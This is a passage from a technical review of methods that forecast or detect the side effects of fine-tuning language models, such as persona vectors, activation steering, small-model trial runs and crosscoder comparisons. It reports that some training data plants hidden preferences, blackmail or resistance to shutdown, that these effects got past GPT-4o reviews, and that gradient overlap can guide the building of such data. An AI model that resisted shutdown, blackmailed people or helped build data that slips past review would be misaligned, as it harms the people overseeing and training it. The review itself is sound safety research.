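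Many tests use a setting between these two extremes. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* rated the harm of responses from models that sampled only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 80%. Suppose a harmful request has only two possible first tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure". If "Sorry" has a probability of 81%, a model with this setting always refuses. If training lowers that probability to 79%, the model can also sample "Sure", and it complies 21% of the time. The tests also used a temperature setting, which moves this threshold but doesn't remove it.

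The number of such flips depends on how close the starting model is to changing its answers. Suppose training raises the refusal margin by 0.1 on each of 1,000 harmless questions, and the model always gives its most likely answer. If the starting margins are spread evenly between −2 and 2, about 25 answers become refusals. If every margin starts at −1, none do, even though the average rise is the same. A developer can measure the starting margins before training, and would get a better forecast by adding the predicted change to each one and counting how many cross zero.

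The wording of the probe set adds another difficulty, because a model can refuse in many ways. Suppose the probability of the refusal in the probe set falls from 10% to 5%, while the probability of another wording rises from 10% to 40%. The probe loss rises by 0.69, which suggests less refusal, but the total probability of these two refusals has grown from 20% to 45%.

A model can also begin to change internally before its behaviour shows it. In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained one student on 100,000 of the teacher's number sequences with no added data, and it never answered in German. Its activations had still shifted slightly towards those of a model instructed to speak German. For prompts with the name Michael, the shift was 100, on a scale where the instruction produced a change of 736. Another student, trained on 5,000 of those sequences and 100,000 ordinary ones,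 shifted by 600 and answered in German 74% of the time. Someone who checked only the first student's answers would have counted a forecast of more German as a false alarm.

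## Forecasts that do not use gradients

Developers can also forecast side effects from a model's activations, from the text of the training data, or from a trial run that uses less compute. None of these methods needs a gradient for every example, and some produce sample answers, which are easier to interpret than a predicted change in loss.

### Projecting the data onto a trait

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery. A researcher finds one by taking the model's average activation over answers that show the trait and subtracting its average over answers that don't.

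To forecast how a dataset will change the trait, the researcher compares each training answer yᵢ with the answer ŷᵢ that the starting model would give to the same prompt:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ (a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)) · v

Here a is the average activation over an answer in one layer, and v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. A positive score predicts more of the trait. Suppose each activation has only two numbers and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the training answers average (3, 1) and the model's own answers to the same prompts average (1, 1), the score is 2.6 − 1.4 = 1.2. The 1.4 is subtracted because it is already present in the model's usual answers.

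Persona vectors seem to last through training better than many gradients do. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took persona vectors from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and added them to the activations of the finished chat model, where they still changed how strongly the model showed each trait. This is evidence that the vectors can control behaviour, which doesn't necessarily mean they can forecast it well.

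As with gradient overlap, someone has to name the trait in advance, and examples that the starting model would have written itself score zero. The score would therefore not predict the mixing effects that Clarke and colleagues found.

### Imitating training by changing the activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, imitate the effect of a dataset without changing any weights. They run each training example through the starting model, record the activation h at its last token in every layer, and average these over the dataset. When the model answers a test question, they add the average to its activations:

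ã = a + α · (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

They choose the strength α, then sample answers and count how many show the behaviour. The forecast is therefore a rate that a developer can compare directly with the rate after training.

The method was tested on data that seem unrelated to the behaviour they cause, such as number sequences from a model instructed to love pandas. The table shows the results for Qwen3 14B. The first four rows give the share of answers that name the target as a favourite, and the remaining rows give the share of jailbreak prompts that produce an unsafe answer.

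| Training data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference for pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Hidden preference for the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Hidden preference for Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Hidden preference for New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Harmless instructions on safety topics | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Harmless instructions on other topics | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
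| Secure code | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Insecure code | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but was far too low, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. With Qwen2.5 32B, the forecast on the panda data was also far too low, at 23.2% compared with an observed rate of 63.4%.

Seven of the eight predicted directions in the table are correct, but always predicting an increase would have done equally well. The method comes close to doing this. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and looked for the strongest effect that left the answers coherent. Because a strength of 0 gives the original rate, this search will rarely predict a fall. For harmless instructions on other topics, a strength of 1 would have given 46.9%, closer to the actual outcome than the 52.1% they reported, so they didn't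 simply pick the strength that best matched the outcome. At a strength of 3, the forecast dropped to 1.1% as the answers turned into nonsense.

On the four safety datasets, the forecasts missed by an average of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change. The forecasts also ranked both sets of instructions as riskier than both sets of code, when the reverse was true.

The average activation does not reflect how long training will last. With a strength of 2, the Reagan forecast was between 17.6% and 21.4% whether the researchers used 4 examples or 256, while the real run used 8,747. The method is fast because a small sample is enough. On a single A100 GPU, a forecast for the panda data took 449 seconds, compared with 2,519 for LoRA training. But ignoring the length of training may also explain why the method missed such a large change.

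The result for hidden preferences is still useful because simpler checks, a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, detected no bias in any of the four datasets. GPT-4o missed it even though it was given an explanation of subliminal learning and the preference to look for.

### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Emergent misalignment affects some questions much more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations on each test question before fine-tuning to try to predict which questions would be most affected.

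They measured how much of the last-layer activation a of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lay along each of 150 random directions d, using (a · d)². They then fine-tuned the model on insecure code or risky financial advice, and a judge scored the harmlessness of its answers from 0 to 100. To predict each question's score from the 150 measurements, they fitted a Lasso regression, a linear model that gives most of its inputs zero weight.

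The regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in harmlessness on questions left out of the fitting. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for predicting the average score every time. When the researchers shuffled the scores 200 times, no shuffled version did as well. Activations from the pretrained model, before any chat training, worked about as well as those from the chat model.

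This is good evidence that the starting model contains information about where misalignment will appear, but the method isn't a forecast from the starting checkpoint, because the regression is fitted to the scores of a model that has already had the harmful training. The activations of the test questions are also the same whatever the training data, so they can't be used to tell which of two datasets is more dangerous. A developer could still save some testing by scoring a few hundred questions after training and using the regression to decide which others to check. The method would need to predict better than a regression on the text of the questions, since people can also guess that a question about weapons is riskier than one about dinner.

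Zhang and colleagues also made a measurement that does depend on the training data. Before fine-tuning, they calculated how much of each test prompt's activation lay in the 128 main directions of the training prompts' activations. After fine-tuning, the activations of prompts with more overlap had shifted more like those of the training prompts. In the middle layer, a fitted curve explained 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% with random directions. In the last layer, the figures were 26% and 4%. The overlap helps predict which other prompts fine-tuning will affect in a similar way inside the model, much as the kernel K does in Ren and Sutherland's formula, but it doesn't indicate whether the effect is harmful.

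### Reading the training data

The easiest way to forecast side effects is to give the data to a person or a language model and ask what fine-tuning on it will do. Ye and colleagues tested this on 64 of the 6,575 datasets they had built to have surprising side effects. Each had about 150 ordinary-looking examples, and readers chose from eight possible behaviours, such as giving instructions for self-harm or speaking as if in the 19th century.

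Many datasets caused more than one of the eight behaviours, so a random guess was right half the time. Machine-learning researchers were right in 63% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%. The model's score is less impressive than it looks because about 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist being shut down, and GPT-5.6 Sol often gave that answer when it missed the behaviour that the dataset was built to cause. Giving that answer every time would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers did. On the harder test of naming the intended behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

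A language model can also suggest side effects without being given a list of candidates, which gradient overlap can't do. Claude Opus 4.8 named four possible side effects for each dataset, and for 19% of the datasets a judge found that none of the four matched the intended behaviour. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets that fool language models used in this way, so side effects may be easier to predict from ordinary data.

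Obvious similarity between tasks is a poor predictor of how fine-tuning on one will affect another. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others. The table shows some of the accuracies.

| Fine-tuned on | School mathematics | Shop reviews (Flipkart) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|
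| Nothing | 9.8% | 63.6% | 51.5% |
| Arithmetic | 13.4% | 57.9% | 53.0% |
| Programming | 19.2% | 70.9% | 51.2% |
| Logical relations between sentences | 9.3% | 5.9% | 53.5% |
| Shop reviews (Amazon) | 13.0% | 40.0% | 69.1% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 12.8% | 85.6% | 91.5% |

Programming data helped with school mathematics more than arithmetic data did. Learning to rate Amazon reviews made the model worse at judging Flipkart reviews, while learning to rate film reviews made it much better. Measures of similarity in style and meaning also failed to predict which datasets would help with mathematics.

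Krishna and colleagues trace some of the effects to simpler properties of the data. The mathematics answers were closer in length to the programming answers than to the arithmetic answers, and the trained models partly copied the length of their training answers. The balance of labels also mattered. A model trained on the original Flipkart data, where most reviews are positive, scored 77.2% on film reviews, but one trained on a version with more negative reviews scored 57.8%. Answer length and label balance take seconds to compute, so a test of gradient overlap should include them as baselines. The model was a base model with no chat training, so some of these changes may come from learning an answer format that a chat model would already know.

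### Trial runs

A developer can also fine-tune a small model on the planned data and test it. The results reflect curvature, the optimiser and interactions between examples, which a first-order forecast leaves out. The trial is useful only if the large model behaves in the same way.

Ye and colleagues provide the most evidence on whether side effects carry over from one model to another. They found all their datasets by fine-tuning Qwen3 1.7B, then used the same data to train five other models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a side effect as carrying over if the behaviour became significantly more common than in the model's original answers.

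| Datasets whose side effect carried over | Share |
|---|---|
| To Qwen3 14B | 82% |
| To all five other models | 72% |
| To all five, when every language-model reader had predicted it | 84% |
| To all five, when no reader had predicted it | 53% |

A side effect in the small model is a good reason to worry about a model eight times larger. But trial runs are less reliable for surprising side effects, which are the ones developers most need them to catch. The share also varied by behaviour, from 85% for the 19th-century persona to 55% for encouraging drunk driving.

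These figures don't measure how often a trial on a small model misses a side effect that would appear in a larger one, which is what a developer needs to know when a small trial finds none. The study included only datasets that had changed the 1.7-billion-weight model, so it excludes data that affect only larger models. Some datasets also failed to reproduce their effect when Ye and colleagues trained the same model again, so a single trial can miss an effect even on a model of the right size.

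Training the full-sized model on a sample of the data avoids the difference in model size, but it can miss effects that appear only with more data. In Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs, for example, Llama's refusals weakened with 5,000 harmless examples but not with 100. A sample may also leave out the examples that cause a side effect. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the answers to 89 prompts were enough to increase blackmail, and a random 1% sample would on average contain fewer than one of those prompts.

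Stopping a full run early has a similar weakness. *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts how well fine-tuning will work, notes that extrapolating from short training curves often fails for language models because performance can reverse direction or change late. The training loss can still serve as a warning. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, and the models with lower loss on that data tended to give more harmful answers to 320 other questions (the correlation between loss and harmlessness was 0.75).

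*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) is a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception. For each question, a forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning will meaningfully increase the failure. The paper's forecaster did better than a simple one that had access to weaker models' behavior after training on the same data. The paper concludes that forecasts aren't yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data.

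### When the model has already changed

If a forecast fails, other methods can help a developer find out what changed. These methods require the finished model, as does the KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues used, but unlike KL they can indicate what kind of behaviour to examine.

MNEME, from Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, compares the original and fine-tuned models on general text, without using the fine-tuning data. It passes about 200 million tokens through both models and trains a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features shared by two models. For each feature, it estimates a strength β in each model by finding the value that minimises

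‖h − ĥ − βd‖²

where h is the model's activation, ĥ is the crosscoder's reconstruction without that feature, and d is the feature's direction. If β rises from 0.4 to 1.2, fine-tuning has tripled the feature's strength. A language model then describes the features in words, and the developer can see which subjects have grown or shrunk.

The abstract reports an accuracy of up to 95%, but the detailed results vary.

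| Change to the model | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess from the training subject |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning hazardous knowledge, three models | 92–98% | Much lower |
| Insecure code, harmful behaviours | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Ten examples that teach absolute obedience | 82.2% | 37.1% |
| Harmless instructions from Alpaca | 92.9% | 94.1% |

For the last three rows, these figures measure only the share of real side effects that MNEME found. In each row, precision is 100% and accuracy equals recall but is below 100%, so every test case must have been a real side effect. A method that flagged every case would have scored 100%. In a separate test of which academic subjects got worse after training on insecure code, accuracy was 92.2%, but MNEME found only 63% of the affected subjects.

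MNEME's main advantage is that developers don't have to name the side effect first. If it finds that a feature for deception has become stronger, the developer can write a probe set for deception and use it to check the next dataset. But features measured on general text can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual situations.

Another approach is to train a model to report how it has changed. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B that others had published. They measured how each differed from its original on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a fine-tuned model report whether it has become safer, riskier or neither in a given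 category.

| Test of the adapter | Qwen | Always the commonest label | Gemma | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 72.6% | 64.6% | 60.6% | 53.7% |
| Familiar models, new categories | 66.9% | 43.7% | 61.2% | 45.0% |
| New models, new categories | 56.3% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 51.0% |

The last row most closely matches the problem a developer faces after an unexpected side effect. In that row, the adapter did only slightly better for Gemma than always giving the same answer. A simple classifier on the same activations beat the adapter in some tests, so the adapter's reports may add little to what a developer could read directly from the activations. Unlike the classifier, though, the adapter can write a longer description of the change.

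Earlier adapters of this kind learned to report behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and even this ability doesn't always carry over to new models. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tried one adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, and its report rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the version, so a model that reports no change may still have changed.

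### How the methods compare with gradient overlap

The results in this table come from different tasks and measures, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Must someone name the behaviour first? | Needs a trained model? | Cost | Best tested result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient overlap | Yes | No | About one training pass over the data | Attack success of 66.5% after training on the highest-scoring examples, 3.8% after the lowest |
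| Persona vectors | Yes | No | One new answer per training prompt, plus activations | Early vectors still steer the finished model, which doesn't test the forecast |
| Average activations (Wang, Xu and colleagues) | Yes | No | 449 seconds, against 2,519 for training | 25.8% forecast, 30.0% observed |
| Activations on test questions (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, to fit the regression | A full run, then one pass per question | 52% of variation between questions explained |
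| Language model reads the data | No | No | A few requests | Right in 86% of trials, against 50% for guessing |
| Trial on a small model | Yes, to test for it | A small one | One small training run | 82% of side effects carried over from 1.7 to 14 billion weights |
| MNEME | No | Yes | 200 million tokens through two models | 98% on one unlearned model |
| Trained introspection | Yes, as a category | Yes, and many others to train the adapter | A few questions, once the adapter exists | 72.6%, against 64.6% for a constant answer |

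No published test seems to compare gradient overlap with all these methods on the same fine-tuning runs. The closest comparisons are about selecting examples from a single dataset. He et al. found the most damaging examples more reliably with gradients than with activations. Reddy et al. found that filtering examples by gradient overlap made models harder to jailbreak than filtering them by a language model's ratings did.

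Ye and colleagues' collection is large enough to compare gradient forecasts with language-model readers directly, but the way they built it could bias the result. They produced some of the datasets by training a generator to write examples, and rewarded each example for how much a single training step on it would favour answers that show the target behaviour over neutral ones. To first order, this reward is gradient overlap with a two-answer probe set. These datasets did change the model's behaviour, which is evidence that overlap can guide the construction of harmful data. Because of this reward, however, a gradient forecast would have an unfair advantage on them, while a language-model reader would have a disadvantage on datasets that Ye and colleagues selected to fool such readers. A fair comparison would report results separately for each construction method and add ordinary datasets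 that were not designed to have side effects.
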